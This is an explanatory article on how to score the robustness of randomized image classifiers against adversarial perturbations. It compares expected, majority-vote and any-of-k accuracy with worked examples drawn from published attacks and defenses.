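# Scoring the robustness of a classifier whose predictions are random

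## What is a random classifier, and how is it attacked?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are deterministic, meaning they give the same photograph the same label every time. A random classifier uses chance, so it may label the same photograph "cat" once and "dog" the next time. Engineers usually add the randomness as a defense against people who tamper with inputs to cause a wrong label. Testing this defense requires attacking it and scoring the results. Scoring is harder than for a deterministic classifier because a tampered photograph may fool a random one only some of the time.

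### Adversarial examples and the deterministic score

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would notice no difference. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a king penguin that an image network labels correctly. When a faint pattern, called the perturbation, is added to the photograph, the network labels it "chihuahua". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) requires an adversarial example to be a small distance from the original and to be labeled wrongly. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

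The perturbation budget defines how small the attacker's change to an image must be. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a picture is 3,072 numbers. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write the same budget as 0.031.

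This measure of distance, the largest single change, is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, or 100 pixels by 25. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Scores under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable.

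For a deterministic classifier h, an image x with true label y, and a budget ε, either some perturbation δ within the budget produces a wrong label or none does. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which none does:

robust accuracy = 1 − average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{h(x + δ) ≠ y}

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so each image contributes either 1 or 0.

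Testers can't check every perturbation, so they search for one that fools the classifier, commonly with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's score for the true label falls. It then moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats tens or thousands of times. The search can miss a perturbation that works, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used a better attack to reduce one CIFAR-10 defense's accuracy to 30%, from 80% under its designers' own attack.

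Papers also differ in the denominator they use. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), divide by only the number of images that the model labels correctly before the attack. A model that gets 90 of 100 clean images right, and 45 of those right under attack, scores 50% by that convention and 45% by the formula above.

### Where the randomness comes from

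*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomized classifier as one that assigns each input a probability distribution over labels and outputs a label sampled from it. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on one label.

The simplest way to make a classifier random is to add noise to its input. Pinot and colleagues add Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to the pixels and then run an ordinary network. An attacker who changes the image by at most α in ℓ2 norm can raise the probability of a wrong label by at most 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α and σ are both 0.5, the limit is 0.38, so if the noisy network gets an image wrong 10% of the time, an attacker can raise that to at most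 about 48%. Other designs put the randomness inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off randomly chosen neurons on each run.

Random input transformations change the whole image. The defense of Xie and colleagues resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position and pads it with zeros to 331 by 331. A single image can be transformed in 12,528 ways. The defense reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points across four networks.

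A system can also hold several trained networks and pick one at random for each query, which is called a randomized ensemble. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) made the theoretical case for it by treating defender and attacker as opponents in a zero-sum game. The practical attraction is that it needs less computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that an ordinary ensemble runs all its members on every input, which takes four to five times the computation, while a randomized one runs a single member.

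Diffusion purification cleans the input before classifying it. A diffusion model is a network that generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, mix a modest amount of noise into the incoming image, let a diffusion model remove it, and pass the result to a standard classifier. Adding and removing the noise both use fresh random numbers. There must be enough noise to mask the perturbation but not so much that it erases what the picture shows. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that across many inputs close to one image, the model's internal noise had about 170 times as much effect on the cleaned picture as the differences between the inputs.

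Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Let a be the probability of the most likely label under the noise and b that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most likely label stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)). With σ = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, that radius is 0.64. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. The guarantee covers an idealized, deterministic classifier that always returns the label with the highest probability. No one can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the working version estimates them from a sample of noisy copies and abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000. The working version's output is therefore still random,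 and an attacker who cannot change the winning label may still be able to force many abstentions.

### Draws, answers and tries

Papers on random classifiers often use one word for several different events. A draw is one sample of the classifier's internal randomness, which gives one predicted label. An answer is what the deployed system returns to a user, and it may combine n draws or use only one. A try is one submission of an input by the attacker, which gets one answer.

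The resizing defense uses a single draw for each answer. The defense in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) transforms n copies of the image at random, runs the network on each and averages the scores into one answer. Submitting the same picture three times to a smoothed classifier with n = 100 counts as three tries and gives three answers, but takes 300 draws.

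For a given input, p is the probability that one draw is wrong, and q is the probability that one answer is wrong. They are equal when n is 1. When n is larger they can differ widely, because combining draws can hide occasional errors. Both depend on the input. A clean image may have a p of 0.02 and a perturbed copy of it a p of 0.6. For a randomized ensemble, p is the sum of the selection probabilities of the members that the input fools. If the system picks among three networks with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an image fools the first and the last, p is 0.7. For noise or diffusion purification, a tester has to estimate p by sampling. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) instead uses p for the probability that the label is right.

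### What the attacker knows, and when

The attacker fixes the input first, and the system draws its randomness afterwards. Athalye and colleagues grant the attacker full knowledge of the network and the defense "but not test-time randomness (only the distribution)". In a randomized ensemble the choice of network does not depend on the input, so, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, stress, no attacker can tamper with it. With r for the randomness and f_r for the classifier under that draw, the average error under attack is:

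average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of P_r[f_r(x + δ) ≠ y]

The maximum stands outside the probability, which means that one perturbation has to serve against every draw.

It matters whether the attacker chooses a perturbation before or after the network is drawn. For some images, each of two networks can be fooled, but no single perturbation fools both. An attacker who knows which network will be used always succeeds on such an image, while one who must choose the perturbation before an even random draw succeeds half the time, so p is 0.5. Any gain from a randomized ensemble comes from images of this kind. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in 2023 that an even choice between two networks beats the better of them exactly when the share of such images exceeds the gap between the two networks' error rates under attack. Even then, the error cannot fall below half that of the worse network. Such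 images are scarce in practice, because a perturbation that fools one network tends to fool others.

An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture, the weights and the distribution of the randomness, and can therefore run a private copy of the system any number of times without submitting anything to the real one. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and read the output, which may be a full set of class scores or just the top label. The attacker whom Lucas and colleagues study sees only the label and submits the same input repeatedly. In practice, an attacker may use both kinds of access by preparing an image on a private copy and then sending it to the deployed system, and only submissions to the deployed system count as tries.

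Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the usual way to find an input with a high q. PGD relies on a gradient, but a random classifier's gradient changes on every run, so a step that works against one draw may be useless against the next. With EOT, the attacker runs the classifier m times on the current input, with fresh randomness each time, and follows the average of the m gradients. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method for physical objects that had to fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues applied it to random defenses. By averaging ten draws per step, they reduced stochastic activation pruning to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Xie and colleagues had judged it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 of their patterns at once, and their strongest attack had left one of their networks, Inception-v3, with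 32.8% accuracy. EOT, which only samples the patterns, reduced that to 0.0%.

Averaging is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes fails. Gao and colleagues attacked five published defenses with a single draw per step, after adjusting the number and size of the steps, and succeeded on between 96.1% and 100% of images. They attribute this to the many steps of an ordinary attack, which already average over a small amount of randomness. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that the averaged gradient can point between two networks' weak spots and produce a perturbation that fools neither, even though a perturbation with a p of 0.5 exists. For diffusion purification, Liu and Wei found a correlation of only 0.17 between the EOT attack and the best attack on one particular draw. The low correlation does not entirely reflect a weakness in EOT, because an attacker who must choose a perturbation before the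 draw cannot target that draw. Still, the q that a tester reaches is only a lower bound on the worst q within the budget.

### From a probability to a score

An attack on a deterministic model either succeeds or fails on each image, so the score comes from counting the images on which it fails. When the model is random, the attack instead leaves each image with a probability q of being misclassified. If q is 0.3 for some image, a tester could give the system 0.7 of a point, a whole point because the right label is still the most frequent, or nothing because an attacker with several tries will probably succeed.

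Athalye and colleagues also tested their own attacks under a deliberately hard rule, which counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong 10 times out of 10. Under that rule, an image with a q of 0.3 would almost always pass as robust, since ten wrong answers in a row would occur about six times in a million. The resizing defense still had 0.0% accuracy. They reported accuracy "below 10%" for stochastic activation pruning, at the same budget that had given 0%.

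## How can three scoring rules disagree about the same classifier?

Each of the three ways to score an image with a q of 0.3 becomes a scoring rule when a tester applies it to every image in a test set. The three rules give a deterministic classifier the same score, but their scores for a random classifier can differ by more than 60 percentage points.

### Expected, majority-vote and any-of-k accuracy

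Suppose an attacker has perturbed every image in a test set, and the system bases each answer on a single draw, so p and q are equal. Each image has its own q.

Expected accuracy is the average chance of a right answer:

expected accuracy = average over images of (1 − q)

A tester who submits each perturbed image once will get about this share of right answers.

Majority-vote accuracy depends on the label that the classifier returns most often for each image. The image scores 1 if that label is the true one and 0 if it is not:

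majority-vote accuracy = average over images of 1{the true label is the most frequent over many draws}

With two classes, the true label is the most frequent exactly when q is below 0.5. The definition assumes many draws because a vote over a few draws can be wrong by chance.

Any-of-k accuracy gives the attacker k tries at each image and counts the attack as a success if any of them gets a wrong answer. The system draws fresh randomness for each try, so the chance of k right answers in a row is the chance of one right answer raised to the power k, as Lucas and colleagues note:

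any-of-k accuracy = average over images of (1 − q)^k

When k is 1, this is the same as expected accuracy.

For a deterministic classifier, q is always 0 or 1. All three rules score an image 1 when q is 0 and 0 when q is 1, so they all give the ordinary robust accuracy. The fact that a rule extends the ordinary score to random classifiers is therefore no reason to prefer it over the other two.

The names of these rules vary between papers. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues) collects N answers for each attacked image. Its "average robustness" is the share of answers that are correct, and its "worst-case robustness" is the share of images for which all N answers are correct, which in expectation is any-of-N accuracy. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports worst-case robustness and a majority-vote score. "Worst-case" here refers to the worst of the N draws. In most writing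 on adversarial examples it refers to the worst perturbation, which the attacker also looks for under all three rules.

### Two classifiers with the same average

Classifier A always fails on 10% of the attacked images and never on the rest. Classifier B fails on each attacked image with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 90% | 100% |
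| Any-of-2 accuracy | 90% | 81% |
| Any-of-10 accuracy | 90% | 35% |
| Any-of-50 accuracy | 90% | 0.5% |

The two classifiers are equally robust by expected accuracy. B is better by 10 points under majority vote, because its most frequent prediction is correct on every image. A is better by 55 points with ten tries per image.

Suppose the attacker submits each of 1,000 images ten times. Both classifiers then give about 1,000 wrong answers out of 10,000. All of A's wrong answers fall on the same 100 images, so the other 900 are safe however often the attacker tries. B's are spread over about 651 images, which leaves only about 349 with no wrong answers. An attacker who needs one success per image gains nothing from a second wrong answer on the same image, so wrong answers do the most damage when they are spread evenly.

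Expected accuracy limits the values the other two scores can take. If expected accuracy is a, any-of-k accuracy can't be higher than a or lower than a^k. Classifier A is at the upper limit and B is at the lower one. Majority-vote accuracy can't be lower than 2a − 1, because the vote is wrong only on images with a q of at least 0.5, and when the average q is 1 − a, at most a fraction 2(1 − a) of images can have a q that high. A classifier that fails slightly more than half the time on 20% of images, and never on the others, comes close to that limit. Its expected accuracy is about 90%, but its majority-vote and any-of-10 accuracies are both about 80%. So if we know only that expected accuracy is 90%, majority-vote accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and any-of-10 accuracy anywhere from 35% to 90%.

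Real defenses fall between A and B. Wang and colleagues attacked three versions of diffusion purification and collected ten answers per image. Between 32.6% and 46.3% of the images, depending on the defense, had a mixture of right and wrong answers.

### Which perturbation is the worst?

An attacker can usually choose among many perturbations, each of which gives the image a different q. With two classes, the perturbation with the highest q is the worst for the defender under all three rules, because raising q lowers both 1 − q and (1 − q)^k and can turn a correct vote into a wrong one but never the reverse. A tester therefore needs only one attack.

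That attack has to continue after the majority vote becomes wrong. Under the majority vote, a q of 0.51 is as bad as a q of 1, so an attack aimed at the vote can stop at 0.51. If a tester reuses the resulting images to compute expected accuracy, the classifier will score 49% on an image where a longer attack might have reduced its score to zero.

With more than two classes, the vote also depends on how the wrong labels are spread. Suppose there are ten classes, and a perturbed image gets its true label on 40% of draws, while the other nine labels share the remaining 60% evenly, at 6.7% each. The image scores 0.4 on expected accuracy. It scores 1 on the vote, because 40% is far ahead of 6.7%. Its score for surviving ten tries is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 0.0001. With ten classes, the true label can win the vote with a share of just over 10%, when q is almost 0.9.

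The worst perturbation can now differ from rule to rule. Suppose that a second perturbation of the same image gives the true label on 45% of draws and a single wrong label on the other 55%. Its q is 0.55, compared with 0.6 for the first, so an attacker with one try or ten should prefer the first. But only the second beats the vote. An attack that maximizes only q would pick the first, and a tester who then took a vote would record the image as robust. To measure majority-vote accuracy properly with many classes, the tester has to run an attack that pushes the draws towards a single wrong label.

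The spread of the wrong labels also matters to an attacker who wants a particular label. With the first perturbation, each wrong label comes up on only 1 draw in 15, but an attacker who needs "dog" will still get it at least once in ten tries about half the time. The formula for any-of-k accuracy stays the same for a targeted attack, except that q becomes the probability of the attacker's chosen label.

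### Expected accuracy as a payoff

Researchers who treat attack and defense as a game score by expected accuracy. Pinot and colleagues define the loss of a randomized classifier m, on an image x with true label y, as

loss = P[ŷ ≠ y], where ŷ is a label sampled from m(x)

This is q, which they call the natural extension of the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average of q under the strongest attack is the adversarial risk, and expected accuracy is 1 minus this risk.

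For a fixed perturbation, the expected error of a randomized ensemble is the weighted average of its members' errors, so it is linear in the selection probabilities. Classical results on zero-sum games need a payoff with this linearity. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, use it to prove that, when both sides may randomize, the lowest error a defender can guarantee by announcing a mixture of classifiers equals the highest error an attacker can guarantee by announcing how the inputs will move, so neither side loses by moving first. Any-of-k error is not linear in the selection probabilities when k is above 1, so this theorem does not cover it.

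Proofs of robustness also become simple. Pinot and colleagues derived their limit for added noise from the total variation distance, the largest change that a perturbation makes in the probability of any set of labels. The wrong labels are one such set, so q can rise by no more than this distance. On CIFAR-10, their networks with added noise had a clean accuracy above 82% and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5. That guarantee is for a single try. For ten tries, it implies only that accuracy is at least 0.45 to the tenth power, or about 0.03%, though the true figure may be much higher.

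Expected accuracy also takes little computation to estimate. If a tester samples one prediction per image and scores it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, each image's expected score is 1 − q. The mean score over all the images is therefore an unbiased estimate of expected accuracy, whatever the values of q. Its error shrinks as the tester adds images, and with 1,000 images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. For a randomized ensemble, the tester can calculate expected accuracy without sampling, and *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* reports exact accuracies.

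Kassis and colleagues call it statistically invalid to test a purification defense with one draw per image. They are right about any single image, because you can't tell from one answer whether q is 0.1 or 0.9. For the average over a test set, one draw per image is noisy but valid. With their 256 images, the standard error is at most about 3 points. One draw per image is not enough to estimate any-of-k accuracy, however many images are tested. With one answer per image, classifiers A and B both give about 10% wrong answers, and no analysis of those answers can tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate of robustness to k tries needs at least k answers per image.

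Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, also allow a single try. They define robustness through a game modeled on those that cryptographers use. The attacker may query the classifier freely while preparing an attack, but to score must submit a perturbed image to a separate procedure, which draws fresh randomness, checks the label and accepts only one submission for each starting image. The attacker's score is the share of submissions that succeed, which on average is the mean of q. Sharad and colleagues accordingly compute the error on 100 attacked images by adding up each image's probability of success.

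The stated reason for allowing only one submission is that an attacker could otherwise change a few pixels of a successful image and collect credit for it again and again. That is a good reason to count each image once, but the rule also bars a second submission after a failure, where the reason doesn't apply. An attacker who failed, tried again and succeeded would still have only one success on that image. Any-of-k accuracy allows those further tries and still counts each image only once.

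### What a mixture of two classifiers gains

Meunier and colleagues motivate randomization with an example in which each input is a point on a line. Half of the data is blue and lies at 0. The other half is red, with equal shares at −1 and 1. Classifier f₁ labels points to the left of −0.5 red and all others blue, while f₂ labels points to the right of 0.5 red and all others blue. The attacker can move any point by up to 1.

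Without an attack, each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the data, since f₁ misclassifies the red points at 1 and f₂ misclassifies those at −1. Under attack, each is wrong on all of the data, so both have an adversarial risk of 1. Against f₁, the attacker moves the blue points from 0 to −1, where f₁ predicts red, and the red points from −1 to 0, where it predicts blue. The attacker can leave the red points at 1 in place because f₁ already misclassifies them. The attack on f₂ is the same with −1 and 1 swapped.

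Now suppose the system picks f₁ or f₂ with equal probability for each query. The attacker can still get every red point misclassified by moving it to 0, where both classifiers output "blue". Moving a blue point left fools only f₁ and moving it right fools only f₂, so q is 0.5 either way. The adversarial risk is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, and expected accuracy rises from 0% to 25%.

A formula that Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in 2023 gives the same answer. If two classifiers have adversarial risks η₁ and η₂, and s is the share of images on which an attacker can fool either one but not both at once, the adversarial risk of an even mixture is ½(η₁ + η₂ − s). Here both risks are 1 and s is 0.5, because the blue images are half of the data, so the result is ½(2 − 0.5) = ¾.

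The attacker can randomize too. If the attacker always moves the blue points to the right, a defender who knows this can switch to f₁ alone and cut the risk to ½. An attacker who flips a coin for each blue point keeps the risk at ¾ against f₁, f₂ or any mixture of them.

The gain of 25 points depends on the scoring rule. With two tries, the blue points survive a quarter of the time, and the mixture's accuracy is 12.5%. With ten tries, its accuracy is 0.05%. Under the majority vote, the blue points are tied. If the selection probabilities are even slightly unequal, the attacker moves these points against the likelier classifier, and accuracy is 0%. The example also doesn't show that this task needs randomness. A classifier that always answers "blue" is right on half the data under every rule and for any number of tries.

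The loss with repeated tries can occur on other data too. If an attacker can fool each of two classifiers on every image, an even mixture of them has a q of at least 0.5 on every image, because the attacker can target one of the two. Its any-of-k accuracy is then at most 1 in 2^k, or less than 0.1% for ten tries. Mixing more classifiers can slow the decline. Suppose an attacker can fool any chosen one of ten networks on every image, but never two with the same perturbation. Each network alone has a robust accuracy of zero. The even mixture of all ten is classifier B, with an expected accuracy of 90% and an any-of-10 accuracy of 35%. Keeping 90% over ten tries would take 96 such networks, and even ten would be hard to find in practice.

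The same reversal appears in the drawing that *Randomization matters* uses to explain its method, a scatter of points on both sides of a decision boundary. An attacker can fool the undefended classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training, which means training on perturbed examples, reduces this to 7. The third option is an even mixture of the undefended classifier and a second one built to resist the attack on the first. The attacker always fools the mixture on 2 points and fools it half the time on 9 others, for an average of 6.5, so the mixture is the best of the three against a single try. With two tries, the attacker succeeds on each of those 9 points with probability ¾, which raises the average to 8.75, more than with no defense. With ten tries, the average is almost 11.

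A majority vote removes the gain from such a mixture in a different way. When a system picks between two networks with unequal probabilities, the most frequent label is always that of the likelier network, so the vote gives the same result as using that network alone. The paper used sampling instead of voting so that the minority network would keep its influence. Its mixture for CIFAR-10 picked an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network 20% of the time, and it reported an expected accuracy of 55%, against 42% for adversarial training alone. Under a majority vote, the second network would have made no difference. The 55% did not hold up, because in 2022 Dbouk and Shanbhag built a better attack that lowered the accuracy of mixtures of this type below that of a single adversarially trained network.

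### Can a few fragile images dominate the average?

Kassis and colleagues reject expected accuracy for a second reason. They write that the average mixes up the failures of individual draws with the robustness of images, and that "a few fragile samples can dominate this metric, making it unreliable for deployment".

The claim about a few images is arithmetically wrong. With 256 test images, each contributes at most 1/256 of the score, or 0.39 points. Five images that fail every time lower expected, majority-vote and any-of-k accuracy by the same amount, just under 2 points. Mildly fragile images lower expected accuracy less than they lower any-of-k accuracy. An image with a q of 0.2 loses a fifth of its share under expected accuracy and 89% under any-of-10 accuracy, which Kassis and colleagues themselves use for systems that answer from a single draw.

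The claim about deployment depends on the attacker. If a spammer sends a million different perturbed images through a filter, once each, and the average q is 0.1, about 100,000 get through, whether the filter behaves like classifier A or classifier B. Expected accuracy predicts this number, and the other two rules do not. Majority-vote accuracy, for example, would predict that no spam gets through B.

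The complaint about mixing up draws and images is stronger. An average of 90% doesn't distinguish A from B, but a spammer who can send each image ten times will get about 10% of the images through A and 65% through B.

It also applies when a system combines several draws into each answer by vote, as Kassis and colleagues recommend for diffusion purification. Users of such a system see only the voted answer, so averaging 1 − p over the images scores a classifier that nobody has deployed. The tester should instead average 1 − q, where q is measured on the voted answers.

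## What does a majority vote change?

Some systems draw several labels for each image and return the majority vote. Others return the first label they draw, and only the tester takes a majority vote, to decide whether the system counts as misclassifying the image. The score then describes a majority-vote classifier rather than the system, which returns a single draw.

### The system's vote and the tester's vote

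When the system votes, the vote is part of the classifier, and all three scoring rules apply to the voted answers.

If the tester takes a majority vote but the deployed system answers from a single draw, the score describes a different classifier from the one in use. Classifier B has a majority-vote accuracy of 100% but an any-of-50 accuracy of 0.5%, so the 100% score is very misleading for the deployed system. If the operator also installs a vote of 11 draws, q falls from 0.1 to about 0.0003 and 98.5% of the images are classified correctly on all 50 tries, which makes 100% a fair description.

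A tester can still use a vote as a diagnostic, to see whether a perturbation has changed an image's most likely label or only made errors more frequent. The vote also shows an operator what voting would achieve before adopting it. But the result doesn't measure the robustness of a system that doesn't vote. For example, the purification defense of Nie and colleagues cleans an image once and classifies the result. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) scores this defense with one cleaned copy of each image and with 50. The 50-copy score describes a system that does 50 times the work. Because the paper reports both scores, readers can use the one that matches the system they are evaluating.

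### How a vote changes the failure rate

Suppose there are two classes, n is odd, and each draw is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong when more than half of the draws are wrong:

q = sum over j from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n draws are wrong. With n = 11, the sum runs from j = 6 to j = 11.

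| p (one draw) | q with 11 draws | q with 101 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
| 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

As the vote includes more draws, an error that occurs on a minority of draws becomes rare, and one that occurs on a majority becomes nearly certain. A large vote therefore moves each image's q towards 0 or 1, where the three scoring rules agree.

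A majority vote has less effect when p is near one half. With a p of 0.49, the vote is wrong 42% of the time with 101 draws, 26% with 1,001 draws and 2% with 10,001 draws. If the distance between p and one half is halved, the operator needs four times as many draws to keep the same failure rate. A finite vote is still random, so an attacker can look for the inputs on which it is most random. An operator can remove this randomness by drawing the noise once and reusing it for every submission, as *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes.

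Because the vote is random, an attacker has to decide how often a perturbed image must fool it. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, call an image adversarial at level P if the vote gets it wrong with probability at least P. By the binomial formula, an attacker who wants a level of 0.8 must raise p, the chance that a single draw is wrong, to about 0.62 against 11 draws, but only to about 0.54 against 101. A larger vote helps the attacker on images where p can be raised above one half, and helps the defender on the rest.

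With more than two classes, the formula gives only an upper limit on q. For the earlier image, which gets its true label on 40% of draws, the limit on the failure rate is 0.98 with 101 draws. But the true label would get about 40 votes and each of its nine rivals about 7, so the vote would almost never be wrong.

Gao and colleagues analyze a small task on which the effect of a vote can be worked out exactly. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centered on +1 for one class and on −1 for the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift any input by 1. A classifier that answers by the sign of the input is right on 84.1% of clean inputs and 50% of attacked ones. The defense adds a random number, also with a standard deviation of 1, before taking the sign, and the classifier adjusts for the average of the noise. Clean accuracy falls to 76.0%, and expected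 accuracy under attack stays at 50%. (Gao and colleagues report a rise in robust accuracy from 59.4% to 65.8%, because they divide by the inputs that were right before the attack, and the noise makes that number smaller.)

With the added noise, p under attack is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the inputs, so any-of-k accuracy is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% for ten tries. A majority vote over a very large number of draws cancels the noise, so only the sign of the input matters. Clean accuracy returns to 84.1%, and accuracy under attack is 50% for any number of tries. The defended classifier then behaves like the undefended one, which is an improvement on this task.

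### Votes, averages and unanimity

A majority vote ignores how confident the classifier was on each draw. The last layer of a network gives every label a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. A system can average either the logits or the softmax values over its n draws and return the label with the highest average. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the vote as a special case of such an average, in which each draw gives 1 to its top label and 0 to the others.

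These rules can give different answers from the same draws. Here are two made-up sets of 11 draws from a two-class system:

| Softmax value of the true label | Vote | Averaged softmax | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 on six draws, 0.05 on five | right | wrong | wrong |
| 0.73 on ten draws, 0.000006 on one | right | right | wrong |

In the top row, five high-confidence errors outweigh six low-confidence correct predictions under both kinds of averaging. In the bottom row, a single draw determines the result of averaging logits, because a logit has no upper limit while a softmax value stays between 0 and 1. The binomial formula doesn't hold for either average, so a tester has to measure q directly.

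*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* compares all three rules on its own defense, whose random transformations include blurring and JPEG compression, using photographs in ten classes and a budget of 16/255. The vote had poor clean accuracy and the averaged logits had poor robustness, so the paper uses averaged softmax as a compromise. The comparison covers only one defense and one data set, and the paper's best attack follows the gradient of the averaged logits, which may explain some of the logit rule's poor robustness.

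The same work shows that an attack on a system that combines draws is more effective if it also combines them. The usual EOT attack computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses, as if each draw were a separate answer. With 800 steps and ten draws per step, it left the defense with 71.7% accuracy. Attacking the loss of the averaged softmax values left 65.1%, and attacking a simpler loss of the averaged logits left 58.3%. The paper's complete attack, which also changes the optimizer and the gradient, reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Most of the robustness measured with the usual attack was therefore due to the attack's weakness.

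Averaging can also increase adversarial risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in 2023 that a randomized ensemble never has a higher adversarial risk than its worst member, and constructed an averaged ensemble with a higher risk than every member. Suppose, for example, that there are two classes, and that one network gives the true label a softmax value of 0.6 on image 1 and 0.1 on image 2, and a second network does the reverse. Each network is right on one image. Their average is 0.35 on both, so the averaged ensemble is wrong on both, while an even random choice between the networks is right half the time.

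Gao and colleagues describe a stricter rule, "match all", which returns a label only if all n draws agree and otherwise rejects the input. They judged it too strict to use, because even clean images often fail it. If each draw misclassifies a clean image with probability p = 0.02, 30 draws are all correct only 55% of the time, and 500 draws almost never. Gao and colleagues report that published defenses typically use 1 draw if they have few possible random outcomes, and 500 or more if they have the most randomness. One that classifies randomly cropped patches typically uses 30.

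### A vote that may abstain

Randomized smoothing has a milder form of rejection, since it abstains only when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues judge this by testing whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between the two highest counts. They set the threshold α, the acceptable probability of a mistake, at 0.001. When only two labels receive votes, 100 copies must split at least 67 to 33 for the system to answer. With 1,000 copies, a share of about 55% is enough.

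With probability at least 1 − α, this procedure either abstains or returns the label that would win an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. If the ideal vote is wrong about an image, the system will usually repeat the error. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the system abstains. Even inside the certified radius, an attacker can make it abstain often by leaving the winner just over half of the draws and the runner-up just under half.

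A tester therefore has to say how abstentions count. Cohen and colleagues count them as failures when they compute certified accuracy. An operator who sends abstained images to a human reviewer may prefer to count only wrong labels. If only wrong labels count, q is at most 0.001 on images where the ideal vote is right, and any-of-10 accuracy on those images is at least 99%. Without abstention, q has no such limit, and Lucas and colleagues found that a plain vote over 100 noisy copies still lost accuracy when the attacker could try again.

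Maho and colleagues object that the certified classifier "does not exist in practice". A working version can only approximate it, and a closer approximation takes more computation. To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to bound its probability, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Predicting a label with only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. But small samples can certify only small radii. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ, and 100,000 copies about 3.8σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual 10,000 to 100,000 samples as infeasible for larger classifiers, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still names sampling as a main limitation.

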